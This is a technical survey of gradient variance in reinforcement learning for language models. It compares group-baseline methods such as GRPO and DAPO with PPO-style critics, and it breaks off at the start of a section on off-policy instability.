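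GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which changes how much each prompt counts. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (Decugis, O'Brien et al., 2026) calculates the total weight that each method places on a prompt's successes. If the model succeeds with probability $p$, the weight is about $p(1-p)$ for Dr. GRPO and $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ for GRPO. Under Dr. GRPO, a prompt that the model solves half the time counts about 13 times as much as one it solves 2% of the time, compared with only 3.6 times as much under GRPO. GRPO therefore gives a biased estimate of the gradient of the average success rate, even with perfect sampling.

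### How many episodes does a reliable gradient take?

The noise is easiest to calculate for a policy with a single parameter $\theta$ that succeeds with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. The true gradient of the success rate is $p(1-p)$. Without a baseline, one episode gives an estimate of $1-p$ if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. The variance of this estimate is $p(1-p)^3$, and averaging $N$ episodes divides it by $N$. The squared signal-to-noise ratio, which is the square of the true gradient divided by the variance, is

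$$\frac{N\, p^2 (1-p)^2}{p(1-p)^3} = \frac{N p}{1-p} \approx N p \quad \text{for small } p$$

So the quality of the estimate depends on the expected number of successes, regardless of how many failures there are. For a typical error of 10%, the ratio must be 100. This takes 100 episodes if the model succeeds half the time, 9,900 if it succeeds once in 100 attempts, and about 3.8 million if it succeeds once in 38,000.

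A baseline equal to the value hardly helps when successes are rare. It changes the ratio to $N p(1-p)/(1-2p)^2$, which is only 2% better at $p$ = 0.01. A baseline of $1-p$ would remove the noise completely in this example, but we would need to know $p$ to choose it, and if we knew $p$ we could calculate the gradient without sampling. This baseline also works only because the example has a single parameter, so making failure less likely always makes success more likely. When a model generates text, probability taken from one wrong answer can go to another wrong answer.

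Decugis and colleagues find a similar dependence for language models. A group's gradient compares the average direction of its successes with the average direction of its failures. The variance of this comparison is roughly proportional to $1/(G\,p(1-p))$, so it becomes very large when successes or failures are rare.

### Groups without a signal

A group contributes nothing to the gradient if all its responses earn the same reward. Xu and Ding (2025), in *Single-stream Policy Optimization*, give the probability of this as

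$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

In a group of 16 responses, the chance that all succeed or all fail is 0.003% when the success rate $p$ is 0.5, 19% when $p$ = 0.1, and 85% when $p$ = 0.01. At $p$ = 0.01, nearly all of these groups have no success. They don't push the model in a wrong direction, but generating them takes as much compute as generating useful ones. *QuasiMoTTo* (2026) notes that they also increase the variance of the gradient, because fewer prompts in the batch contribute to it.

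Such groups are common. When Xu and Ding trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO, using groups of eight, the share of samples in groups without a signal rose from roughly 60% to over 80%. These groups can be even more common at the start of training on a difficult task. *AdaC-GRPO* (2026) tested a model on 1,024 hard Sudoku puzzles presented as images, with 16 attempts at each. On 99.7% of the puzzles, all 16 attempts got the same reward, and every one of those attempts was wrong. After the model had trained on easier puzzles, the share of puzzles with identical rewards was 54.7%.

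### Filtering and its cost

In *DAPO*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use dynamic sampling to address this problem. They generate 16 responses per prompt, discard every group whose responses are all right or all wrong, and continue with other prompts until the batch is full. They trained Qwen2.5-32B on mathematics, adding several changes to GRPO one at a time. Dynamic sampling, the last change, raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME problems from 42% to 50%.

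The number of discarded samples depends on how hard the prompts are. If the success rate is 1% on all of them, only 15% of groups survive. The program then has to generate about 108 responses for every 16 it keeps, and throws away 92. Xu and Ding also calculate the cost of staying with one prompt until it has produced both a success and a failure. This takes

$$\frac{1}{p(1-p)} - 1$$

responses on average, which is 3 at $p$ = 0.5, 10 at $p$ = 0.1 and 100 at $p$ = 0.01. They warn that published training curves often count only the updates, while the number of sampling rounds may be five times as high.

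Yu and colleagues found that total training time hardly changed, because training needed fewer updates. They also argue that a few very long responses often determine how long generation takes, so extra responses can run alongside them while adding little time. The extra responses still use computing power. *Selective Rollout* (2026) separates generating responses from updating the model, and finds that filtering saves none of the computation for generation but 32.2% of the time for updates.

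The overall effect varies with the set-up. In *Train Less, Learn More* (2026), a training step of a small Qwen maths model took 34.3 minutes with GRPO, 26.1 with DAPO and 19.1 with the paper's method, which adapts how it samples responses. Average accuracy was between 34.0% and 34.5% for all three methods.

Filtering doesn't help with the hardest prompts. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) objects that DAPO discards most groups from very hard and very easy prompts, which concentrates training on medium ones. Unfiltered GRPO has the same imbalance, because those groups contribute nothing to its gradient either. *Reinforce-Ada* instead samples more responses for hard prompts. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) tries to avoid generating responses that would be discarded by first predicting each prompt's difficulty and keeping the prompts with intermediate predicted success rates.

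Hard prompts are worth the extra samples if the model can learn enough from them. Decugis and colleagues trained models on programming problems and varied the weight of hard ones. Giving hard problems more weight improved pass@k by 5% over GRPO for a model with 7 billion parameters, but the usual emphasis on medium difficulty worked better for one with 32 billion. They suggest that smaller models have more to learn from hard problems, enough to make up for the noisier gradient.

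### Longer responses, noisier gradients

The gradient from a long response sums contributions from many tokens, each with its own randomness. In *VL Norm*, He, Luo and colleagues (2025) measured the effect by generating 128 responses to one maths question with Qwen2.5-7B and averaging their gradients to estimate the true gradient. For part of the network's last layer, the squared distance between a response's gradient and this average grew roughly in proportion to the response's length, so the gradient from a 4,000-token response would have about four times the variance of one from a 1,000-token response.

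He and colleagues explain this by assuming that each token contributes the same variance and that the contributions are uncorrelated. Jang points out that a response of $T$ tokens also has $T(T-1)/2$ pairs of tokens whose contributions may be correlated, and concludes that the variance could grow with the square of the length in the worst case.

If the outcome reward is between 0 and 1 and the individual token directions don't get larger, the average squared length of the gradient estimate can't keep growing quadratically with the number of tokens. Whatever the text so far, the direction for the next token averages zero over the tokens the model might write. The directions of different tokens are therefore uncorrelated, so the average squared length of their sum equals the sum of their average squared lengths, which grows linearly. Multiplying the summed direction by a reward of at most 1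 can't increase its length.

The methods differ in how they combine responses of different lengths. GRPO divides each response's contribution by its length. This lowers the relative noise, but the updates also shrink as responses get longer, which can slow learning late in training. Dr. GRPO divides by a constant, which avoids this problem but leaves more noise. He et al. weight each response by the inverse of its length and rescale the weights to keep their sum constant. For two responses of 100 and 900 tokens, the weights are 0.9 and 0.1 instead of 0.5 each, which reduces the variance of the average from $250V$ to $90V$, where $V$ is the variance per token.

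On the Countdown task, a model with 3 billion parameters reached 86.6% accuracy after 1,000 steps with DAPO. With the new weights, it reached the same accuracy in 375 steps. But a 7-billion-parameter model did slightly better on Countdown with GRPO's weights than with the new ones, at 82.7% against 82.1%.

The paper calls its estimator unbiased, but that is true only if the expected gradient is the same for responses of every length. If correct solutions tend to be shorter than incorrect ones, giving long responses less weight changes the balance between successes and failures. The faster training may therefore come partly from a change in what the model learns, not only from less noise.

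### When finer credit lowers the variance

Rewards for individual steps can make the estimate less noisy. Suppose a response answers ten separate sums and earns one point for each correct answer. The tenth answer can't affect the first nine points. If we give every token the total score, those nine points add noise to the credit for the tenth answer. Jang notes that a per-step estimator can leave them out by crediting each action only with the rewards that come after it.

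Suppose the model gets each of the ten sums right half the time, independently of the others. The total score has a variance of 10 × 0.25 = 2.5. The points from the current answer onward have a variance of 2.5 at the first answer but only 0.25 at the last, and 1.375 on average. Crediting each answer with only those points cuts the variance of the credit almost in half without adding bias.

Jang had claimed in a podcast that treating text as many steps raises the variance, and wrote the note to correct this. When rewards arrive along the way, the per-step estimator should have lower variance because it leaves out rewards earned before each step. If the only reward comes at the end, there are no earlier rewards to leave out. Developers still mostly score whole responses because, as Jang says, it is hard to define a correct reward for each token. They can subtract a different baseline at each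 token, but that requires an estimate of how good the unfinished text is.

### More prompts or more responses?

With a fixed number of samples, a larger group gives a better baseline but leaves room for fewer prompts. Gong and colleagues derive the exact trade-off for RLOO. With $B$ prompts and $G$ responses to each, the expected squared error of the gradient is

$$\frac{c_1}{B} + \frac{c_2}{BG} + \frac{c_3}{BG(G-1)}$$

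Here $c_1$ measures how much the true gradient differs between prompts, $c_2$ measures the noise from sampling responses, and the last term is the extra noise from estimating the baseline. If the total number of responses $BG$ is fixed, the best group size is

$$G^* = 1 + \sqrt{c_3 / c_1}$$

Gong and colleagues estimated these quantities for two Qwen2.5 models partway through training, using only the last four layers. Their results imply a best group size of about 4 for converting numbers between bases, 18 for the school maths problems in GSM8K and 24 for the harder DAPO-Math-17k dataset. The same measurements show how much a poor choice costs. The figures here are squared errors relative to the best group size:

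| Responses per prompt | Base conversion | DAPO-Math-17k |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.20 | 1.78 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.21 |
| 8 | 1.20 | 1.06 |
| 16 | 1.74 | 1.01 |
| 64 | 5.20 | 1.04 |

On the harder dataset, any group size from 8 to 64 is within about 6% of the best. Around 92% of the remaining error comes from the middle term, which depends only on the total number of responses, so a better group size can't reduce it. The best size also changes during training, so Gong and colleagues re-estimate it about every 50 steps. They report that this trained better models than fixed group sizes did, with a modest increase in training time.

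### A baseline that remembers

Xu and Ding's Single-stream Policy Optimization (SPO) samples one response to a prompt at a time instead of a group. Its baseline is a running estimate of the model's success rate on that prompt, stored in a small table with one row per prompt. The estimate works because training returns to the same prompts many times. Older results count for less as the model changes. SPO also samples prompts more often if their estimated success rate is close to 50%.

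The baseline nearly halved the variance of the credit compared with raw rewards. Most of the remaining variance comes from chance differences between individual responses, which no baseline that depends only on the prompt can remove.

Xu and Ding compared SPO with GRPO on Qwen3-8B, which could run Python code while solving maths problems. Each batch had 2,048 responses. SPO used a different prompt for each response, while GRPO used 256 prompts with eight responses each. Averaged over five competition benchmarks, the most common answer among 32 attempts was correct 63.8% of the time with SPO and 60.4% with GRPO. The accuracy of a single attempt was almost the same, at 56.0% and 55.7%. So compared with GRPO, SPO mainly made the model more consistent at giving the right answer on problems it could solve. SPO also needs eight responses per prompt to initialise the table before training.

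### Taking larger steps

Trainers have to take small steps when the gradient is noisy, because a large step in a wrong direction can ruin the model. *Variance-Aware Baselines and Adaptive Learning Rates for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) sets the learning rate according to the estimated signal-to-noise ratio, so steps are larger when the gradient is more reliable. On Qwen3-4B-Base, adjusting the learning rate this way improved results even without the paper's new baseline.

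*Stabilizing Policy Gradients for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (Melo, Abate and Gal, 2025) reports a much larger gain. Its method, CAPO, estimates how each part of a batch would affect the model, accounting for the curvature of the objective (how quickly the gradient changes). It then excludes the tokens likely to cause an unstable update, less than 8% of the total. CAPO trained stably under aggressive settings that made standard methods collapse. On maths problems, it needed up to 30 times fewer samples than GRPO with its usual settings.

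The figure of 30 is a maximum. Much of the gain came from making larger updates safe, which let the model learn more from each batch, so the figure doesn't mean that CAPO reduced the variance of the gradient by a factor of 30. Melo and colleagues add that the thresholds for excluding tokens may need adjusting for other tasks and models, and that longer training runs still need testing.

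## Can a second network learn the value of an unfinished text?

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which John Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2017, trains a second network, called a critic, to provide a separate baseline for each token. The critic is usually a copy of the language model with a new output layer that gives a single number at each position instead of a probability for every possible next token. One forward pass over a response produces a value for every prefix. Training moves these predictions towards the rewards the responses earned.

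Most reinforcement learning on games and robots uses a critic, but *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes critic-free methods as the default for language models. One reason is that a critic as large as the model doubles the memory needed for training. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, add that critics complicate the software and often give unreliable value estimates.

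### From values to advantages

PPO usually turns the critic's predictions into advantages with a formula called generalized advantage estimation (GAE). For each token, it first calculates how much the predicted value changed:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Here $V$ is the critic's prediction, $r_t$ is the reward after token $t$, and the value after the last token counts as 0. The discount factor $\gamma$ is normally 1 for language models. The advantage of a token is its own change plus the later changes, with weights that shrink:

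$$\hat A_t = \sum_{l=0}^{T-t} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}$$

The parameter $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\lambda$ = 0, the advantage is only the change at that token, so it depends heavily on the critic. At $\lambda$ = 1, the intermediate predictions cancel and leave $R - V(s_t)$, the final reward minus a baseline. A wrong prediction then adds noise but no bias, because the baseline doesn't depend on which token comes next.

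In the arithmetic example "17 + 25 =", the true values are 0.72 for the prompt, 0.9 after "4", 1 after "42" and 0 after "43". The first token, "4", receives these credits from an exact critic and from one that always predicts 0.72:

| Critic | Response | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| exact | 42 | +0.18 | +0.23 | +0.28 |
| exact | 43 | +0.18 | −0.27 | −0.72 |
| always 0.72 | 42 | 0 | +0.07 | +0.28 |
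| always 0.72 | 43 | 0 | −0.18 | −0.72 |

With an exact critic and $\lambda$ = 0, the estimated advantage of "4" equals its true advantage of +0.18 in both episodes. With the constant critic and $\lambda$ = 0, "4" gets no credit, because the whole difference between prediction and reward is assigned to the end token. At $\lambda$ = 1, the constant critic does no harm, but it helps no more than a baseline for the whole prompt.

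A fixed $\lambda$ causes trouble in long texts. With $\lambda$ = 0.95 and 1,000 tokens, the final reward has a weight of about 5 × 10<sup>−23</sup> in the first token's advantage, which therefore consists almost entirely of the critic's predictions. A 2025 method called VAPO adjusts $\lambda$ to the response length $L$:

$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha L}$$

For long responses, the final reward's weight in the first token's advantage is then about $e^{-1/\alpha}$, regardless of length. Wei and colleagues calculate a weight of 0.14 for $\alpha$ = 0.5 and 0.51 for $\alpha$ = 1.5.

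### What it costs to check a critic

Researchers can test a critic by having the policy finish the same prefix many times and comparing the critic's prediction with the average score. This average, a Monte Carlo estimate, has no bias, but it takes many continuations to make it precise. For a value near 0.5, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error) is about 0.11 with 20 continuations and 0.03 with 256.

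Comparing two prefixes is harder, because both estimates are noisy. With $n$ continuations of each, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.25}{n} + \frac{0.25}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.5}{n}}$$

If the true values differ by 0.01, sampling 5,000 continuations of each prefix only reduces the standard error to 0.01, which is as large as the difference. Reducing it to half the difference takes 20,000 continuations of each prefix. Testing every prefix of one 1,000-token response with 5,000 continuations would require 5 million continuations, or about 2.5 billion tokens if they end at the same length as the original. Researchers therefore check only a few positions in each response and can detect only fairly large differences.

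### Telling good steps from bad ones

Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2025), in *VinePPO*, compared the predictions of PPO's critic with reference values estimated from 256 continuations of each reasoning step. Their largest model was DeepSeekMath 7B, which they trained on competition problems. They counted a prediction as correct if it was within 0.05 of the reference value. The critic's accuracy started low and gradually rose to 65%. The critic often gave high values to hopeless steps and low values to promising ones.

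The critic was worse at ranking. The researchers sampled five possible next steps from the same prefix and checked whether the critic gave the best one the highest value. Random guessing would succeed 20% of the time, and the critic stayed near that level for most of training. Near-ties between steps can't fully explain this result, because estimates from a few fresh continuations picked the best step with high accuracy. They probably explain some of the errors, since most steps barely change the chance of success.

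The critic's errors also grew as the response went on. Kazemnejad and colleagues suspect this is because early steps resemble the training data, so the critic can rely on memorization, while later steps vary more.

Explained variance, the usual measure of a critic's quality, had not revealed the problem. It was between 0.7 and 0.9, where 1 is perfect. This measure compares predictions with training targets over a whole batch, so a critic can score well by separating likely successes from likely failures without locating the step that made the difference. Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026) also show in *Best Practice Critic Optimization* that if the training targets use a $\lambda$ below 1, they contain the critic's own earlier predictions, so explained variance quickly approaches 1 even if the critic predicts the actual rewards badly.

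### Collapse to the group average

A critic justifies the memory it uses only if it estimates value better than the average score of several responses to the same prompt. In *Hista and Numca*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested this with their State Value Estimation Benchmark (SVEB). They kept the language model fixed while training the critic, and chose problems that the model solved between 10% and 80% of the time. They estimated the reference value of each prefix from 20 continuations.

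In the main comparison, the language model was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and the first four methods used 40 responses. The table gives the average absolute error, so lower is better. Numca and Hista are the paper's own methods.

| Estimate | Maths with many numbers | General maths | Science | General questions | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group average | 0.175 | 0.208 | 0.215 | 0.202 | 0.157 |
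| PPO critic | 0.159 | 0.187 | 0.198 | 0.185 | 0.144 |
| Numca | 0.132 | 0.194 | 0.217 | 0.200 | 0.154 |
| Hista | 0.142 | 0.145 | 0.173 | 0.157 | 0.119 |
| 1 continuation | 0.223 | 0.235 | 0.272 | 0.283 | 0.162 |
| 2 continuations | 0.133 | 0.160 | 0.188 | 0.139 | 0.113 |
| 3 continuations | 0.111 | 0.121 | 0.134 | 0.114 | 0.083 |

The group average gives every prefix of every response to a problem the same value. The critic's error was only 8% to 10% lower than the group average's, even though the critic had trained on the test data. Two continuations gave a better estimate than the critic in every subject. In another test, with a model of 1.5 billion parameters and data the critic had not trained on, the critic's error was 0.161 or 0.169, depending on $\lambda$, and the group average's was 0.164. The critic's predictions clustered tightly around the group average, so Chen and colleagues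 say it collapses to that average.

The reference values are noisy, so even a perfect estimate would show some error. For a prefix with a true value of 0.5, it would differ from a reference value based on 20 continuations by about 0.09 on average. This noise affects every row, so the ranking is still informative, but the relative differences between rows may be larger than they look.

### Flat predictions where values jump

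Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, examined how a critic's predictions change within a response. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on maths problems and sampled 128 to 256 continuations from each of 19 positions in each of 64 responses, at least 155,000 in total. The reference values from these continuations often jumped between neighbouring positions while the critic's predictions hardly moved, and sometimes the predictions moved the wrong way. Li and colleagues call this Value Flattening.

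*TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that correctly reduced a problem to sin² x = 0, then claimed that x = 0 was the only solution. This mistake lowered the estimated chance of success by 0.992, but the critic's prediction rose by 0.036. Over many responses, the critic did no better than chance, getting the direction of change right 50.3% of the time at the first checkpoint and 45.9% at the last.

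Some of these misses come from noise in the reference values, which makes the direction of a tiny change hard to measure. But in a separate test with a fixed policy, leaving out changes that were small compared with their noise raised an ordinary critic's accuracy only from 50.5% to 51.2%.

Li and colleagues found the same flattening in FrozenLake, a game in which an agent crosses an icy grid to reach a goal without falling into a hole. The value of each cell is the probability of reaching the goal from there. As they enlarged the grid without changing the training settings, the critic's predictions became smoother and less accurate, so flattening isn't peculiar to text. The number of states may not be the only cause, because a larger grid may also leave less training data for each cell.

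### Why the predictions come out flat

With $\lambda$ = 1 and an outcome reward, the training target is the same number at every token of a response. Let $v_t$ be the prediction at token $t$, $m$ the average prediction over the response and $R$ the final reward. Each error has two parts:

$$v_t - R = (m - R) + (v_t - m)$$

If we square this and average over all $T$ tokens, the product of the two parts drops out, because deviations from an average sum to zero. The critic's loss for the response, which is the average of $(v_t - R)^2$, is therefore

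$$(m - R)^2 + \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} (v_t - m)^2$$

The first term is small if the average prediction is close to the reward. The last term is the variance of the predictions within the response, so the loss penalises any variation from token to token, including correct variation.

When the model writes 42 in the arithmetic example, the true values are 0.72, 0.9 and 1. Predicting these values gives a loss of 0.029 for this one episode, while predicting their average, 0.873, at all three tokens gives a lower loss of 0.016.

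Over many episodes, predicting the true values gives an average loss of 0.091, weighted by how often the model writes 42, 43 and 32, while a constant prediction of 0.72 gives 0.202. Failed episodes pull down the predictions for "3" and "43" but not for "42", so the critic can learn to tell these prefixes apart. But in long texts, almost every prefix comes up only once. The critic then has to infer from other texts what makes a prefix good or bad, and until it has learned this, it will struggle to do better than flat predictions. The penalty therefore encourages flat predictions when data are scarce, but doesn't make them inevitable.

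Neighbouring prefixes add to the problem. The prefixes of 500 and 501 tokens in a response are nearly identical, so the critic's internal representations of them are similar too. If $h_t$ is the representation that enters the output layer, the gradient for that layer is

$$2(v_t - R)\, h_t$$

Tokens with similar representations and errors of the same sign therefore produce similar updates. Li and colleagues measured the gradients and found that they became less alike as the distance between tokens grew. So a response of 1,000 tokens provides far fewer than 1,000 independent training examples, and its updates push neighbouring predictions in the same direction.

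### Training on fewer positions

Li and colleagues propose a remedy called SP3O. It calculates the critic's loss only at 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through a response, and also at 95% if the response has at least 6,144 tokens. The critic still predicts a value at every token. Compared with PPO, SP3O reduced the squared error in how values vary within a response by 36%, 11% and 21% at the three main positions.

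Using up to eight positions worked about as well, but with 16 or 64 the advantage mostly disappeared. On seven maths benchmarks, the model averaged 45.6% with the fixed positions, 36.6% with three random ones and 37.6% with ordinary PPO. Random positions also limit the variance penalty to three predictions, so a smaller penalty alone can't explain the improvement. Good spacing and coverage of the end of the response seem to matter too. Adding the 95% position cut the repetition rate from 18.3% to 1.1%.

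### Adding up changes in the odds

An ordinary critic predicts the value of each prefix separately. TPPO instead builds each value from the one before it, using a form of Bayes' rule. If rewards are 0 or 1, a value $V$ is a probability of success, and $V/(1-V)$ gives the odds. Writing token $a_t$ changes the logarithm of the odds by

$$\log \frac{V(s_{t+1})}{1 - V(s_{t+1})} - \log \frac{V(s_t)}{1 - V(s_t)} = \log \frac{\Pr(a_t \mid s_t, R=1)}{\Pr(a_t \mid s_t, R=0)}$$

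In the arithmetic example, every successful response starts with "4". The probability of failure is 0.28, and responses that start with "4" account for only 0.08 of that. A successful response is therefore 3.5 times as likely to start with "4" as a failed one. Writing "4" multiplies the odds of success by 3.5, from 2.57 to 9, which raises the value from 0.72 to 0.9.

The TPPO critic outputs one number per token, adds up the numbers so far and converts the total into a probability. If one token lowers the total, later values stay lower unless other tokens raise it again. Training uses only the final rewards, so the formula doesn't guarantee that the learned numbers are correct.

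With a fixed policy, TPPO predicted the direction of change correctly 52.7% of the time, compared with 50.7% for a standard critic with the same loss. During full training, it led PPO by 3.9 to 6.8 percentage points at the last four checkpoints. The signs of its advantages agreed with the Monte Carlo reference 15 to 20 points more often.

Models trained with SP3O and TPPO improved by much more than these modest gains in accuracy might suggest. The table shows average accuracy in percent on seven maths benchmarks:

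| Experiment | PPO | GRPO | New critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| SP3O, Qwen3-4B-Base | 37.6 | 39.3 | 45.6 |
| SP3O, Qwen3-8B-Base | 48.5 | 47.9 | 50.5 |
| TPPO, Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.6 | 35.4 | 41.6 |
| TPPO, Qwen3-8B-Base | 37.5 | 38.5 | 45.9 |

The results don't show which method is better, because the experiments used different training data and settings. Ordinary PPO on the 8-billion-parameter model scored 11 points higher in Li and colleagues' experiment than in Wang and colleagues', and also beat TPPO's result. Differences in set-up can therefore affect scores more than the changes to PPO do.

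TPPO also helped with programming. On LiveCodeBench, Qwen3.5-9B scored 61.9% before training, 57.6% after PPO and 73.1% after TPPO. The method depends on its cross-entropy loss, which suits probabilities. When Wang and colleagues replaced it with the usual squared error, performance deteriorated early in training.

### Borrowing values from other responses

Chen and colleagues' method, Numca, doesn't use a critic. It treats the numbers in a maths solution as milestones and averages the final rewards of all responses that have reached the same milestones. It stores these averages in a table, where different texts such as "So x = 7" and "Thus x = 7" can share an entry. On problems with many numbers, this reduced the error of the group average from 0.175 to 0.132. It didn't help on science problems, where numbers make poor milestones.

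Hista replaces the numbers with the language model's hidden states, the lists of numbers the model computes internally while processing text. For each prefix, Hista finds the most similar prefixes in other responses to the same prompt and averages their final rewards, weighting closer matches more heavily. Across the five subjects, its error was 19% to 30% lower than that of the group average. It was about as accurate as using two continuations, without generating any extra text.

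Better value estimates improved training only slightly when Chen and colleagues added Hista to DAPO on nine base models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Average accuracy on maths benchmarks rose by 0.5 to 2.3 percentage points for eight of the models and fell by 0.4 points for the ninth. SP3O and TPPO brought larger gains, so it is hard to say how much a given improvement in value estimates helps training.

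### One value per prompt from the model itself

*Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (Choi, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) also uses hidden states, but predicts only the value of the prompt. Its method, POISE, makes this prediction with a linear regression on the model's hidden states and its uncertainty about the next tokens. This takes almost no extra computation, because the model has already produced these inputs.

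A baseline must not depend on the response it adjusts, so POISE samples two responses per prompt and calculates each one's baseline from the other. Qwen3-4B averaged 50.1% on seven maths benchmarks when trained this way, and 40.7% when each baseline came from the response it adjusted.

PPO with a full-sized critic reached 49.3% in the same experiment. So a single value per prompt was at least as useful as a critic's separate value for every token, as one would expect if the critic had mostly learned how difficult the prompt was. In training on six subjects with Qwen3-4B, POISE averaged 58.1%, while DAPO with eight responses per prompt averaged 56.8%.

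### Better preparation for the critic

A critic's new output layer starts untrained, so its first advantages can push the policy in the wrong direction. VC-PPO, a 2025 method, pretrains the critic to reduce these early errors. It also trains the critic on the actual final rewards ($\lambda$ = 1), while the policy's advantages can still use a smaller $\lambda$. VAPO combines these ideas with its length-adjusted $\lambda$. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, VAPO did no better overall than ordinary PPO, scoring 32.0% against 34.6% on the smaller base model and 37.6% against 37.5% on the larger one.

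Qi and colleagues found no benefit from pretraining the critic on a set of 1,460 problems that the model could already solve. They instead changed the critic's output layer, which can normally predict impossible values, such as 1.3 when the highest reward is 1. Their method, BPCO, keeps every prediction within the range of possible rewards. In an experiment with about 40,300 problems, removing this limit slowed learning and lowered accuracy on the 2025 AIME problems.

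The critic also received the correct answer, which was never given to the policy. This doesn't change the true value of a prefix, but it lets the critic estimate that value without solving the problem. The added information sped up learning and raised accuracy on the large dataset. On the small one, accuracy on new problems rose faster but began to fall earlier.

The choice of training examples can also distort a critic's values. Some trainers discard responses that hit the length limit. If the critic never learns from them, it estimates the reward only for responses that finish, and training may let more and more responses run too long. *EasyPPO* (Zhou, Mang and colleagues, 2026) therefore keeps these responses when training the critic and discards them only when updating the policy. It also gives less weight to prompts with very noisy rewards, which could otherwise dominate the critic's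 updates.

A single forward pass may be too little computation to judge an unfinished argument. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) reports that ordinary critics don't reliably improve as they get larger, and proposes a critic that writes out its reasoning before giving a value. This produced more accurate values and better-trained models than ordinary critics or methods without a critic, but the critic has to generate text for every value.

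### Sampling the values instead

Kazemnejad and colleagues replaced the critic with the kind of sampling they had used to test it. Their method, VinePPO, generates nine continuations from each reasoning step, averages their rewards and gives all tokens in a step the same advantage. The estimates are unbiased, and they become more accurate later in a response, when the outcome is usually more certain. VinePPO also saves the 112 GB of memory needed to train a critic for a 7-billion-parameter model.

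Each VinePPO training iteration took up to twice as long as a PPO iteration for the 7-billion-parameter model, and up to five times as long for the 1.1-billion-parameter model. But VinePPO needed far fewer iterations, so it matched PPO's best accuracy in about two thirds of the time with the larger model and one third with the smaller. Using nine continuations per step instead of one or three made training faster overall, even though the model had to generate more text.

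Doubling the length of a response roughly quadruples the number of tokens in the continuations, because it doubles both the number of steps and the average length of a continuation. If a response has ten steps, sampling nine continuations from each step generates about 45 times as many tokens as the response itself contains. With 200 steps of the same size, the factor is about 900.

Sampling continuations takes even longer for agents. *ProAct* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained models to play games such as 2048 and Sokoban, where a 4-billion-parameter model needed 3 to 6 seconds per move. It therefore used a program that moves at random to play out the continuations. This is fast enough to average the results of many games, but it estimates how well random play would do from a position, not how well the model would. The shortcut would be useless for ordinary text, because the continuations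 would be random tokens.

### When a critic beats the group average

Qi and colleagues compared BPCO, which used one response per prompt, with a group method that used 16, keeping the total number of responses the same. BPCO did better on a 1.5-billion-parameter model and on Qwen3-30B-A3B, but the two methods did about equally well on the base version of Qwen3-30B-A3B. On open-ended tasks scored by another language model, BPCO learned faster, but the group method eventually caught up. The comparison doesn't count the extra memory and computation that the critic needs.

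Wei and colleagues tested how the result depends on the number of responses per update, $B$, in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. They describe each method by two numbers. The alignment $c$ is the cosine between its average gradient estimate and the true gradient, and the noise scale $\nu$ is the variance of a single response's estimate divided by the squared length of the average. The expected cosine for a batch is then roughly

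$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1 + \nu/B}}$$

Suppose a group method has $c$ = 1 and a noise scale of $\nu$ = 4,000, while a critic reduces $\nu$ to 1,000 but its errors lower $c$ to 0.8. With 100 responses, the critic's gradient has the better direction, with a cosine of 0.24 against 0.16 for the group method. With 10,000 responses, the group method's gradient is better, with a cosine of 0.85 against 0.76, because a larger batch reduces noise but not the critic's bias. The two methods are equal at about 4,300 responses.

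The formula closely matched the measured cosines on simulated control tasks, where the researchers could estimate the true gradient from about two million episodes. For a simulated running robot, the group method's noise scale rose from 144 to 4,032 as episodes grew from 5 to 200 actions, so critics could help more on longer tasks. Setting $\lambda$ to 1 worked almost exactly as well on these tasks as relying lightly on the critic's later predictions, which means the critic was useful mainly as a baseline.

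The runs with language models followed the same pattern. For a 3-billion-parameter model learning maths, the best version of PPO led GRPO by 1.9 to 2.7 percentage points with 4 or 16 responses per update. With 1,024 or 4,096, GRPO matched or beat every version of PPO. For a 4-billion-parameter agent working in a computer terminal, PPO led by up to 5.9 points with 128 or 512 responses, and the methods tied at 2,048. These comparisons favour PPO somewhat because its critics received information hidden from the policy, such as solutions and the tests used for grading. The agent results also come from only one training run per setting.

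For the agent, PPO with 128 responses per update matched GRPO with 512 while using about a quarter of the computation (91 GPU-hours instead of 342). With 2,048 responses, GRPO matched PPO while using 18% to 29% less computation.

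## Why do training runs become unstable?

The formulas for critics and group averages assume that the policy being trained generated the responses, but usually a slightly different policy did. A run with this mismatch can improve for hundreds of updates and then lose accuracy sharply, which researchers call a collapse. Runs can also fail because the policy stops sampling alternatives, even if it generates all its own training text.

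### Two policies from one set of weights

Large training systems use separate programs to write responses and to compute gradients. The two programs can give different probabilities even with the same weights, because computers round numbers and the order of additions can change a rounded sum. *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* (Marek and Ryabinin, 2026) gives an example from a four-bit format, where (0.5 + 0.5) + 2 = 3 but 0.5 + (0.5 + 2) = 2. The program that writes responses produces one token at a time, while the program that computes gradients processes all the tokens of a response together, so they add numbers in different orders.

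Asynchronous training is the other source of mismatch. A synchronous system updates the model only when the whole batch is complete, so most of its processors sit idle until the longest response ends. An asynchronous system keeps generating responses while the model is being updated. In experiments reported in *COPC*, Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that this cut the time per training step on maths problems from 411 to 237 seconds. However, it also makes the responses stale, meaning that they come from older versions of the model. Programming agents can take from minutes to days to finish an episode, so a single episode can contain text from several versions.

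### How quickly the exact correction loses its value

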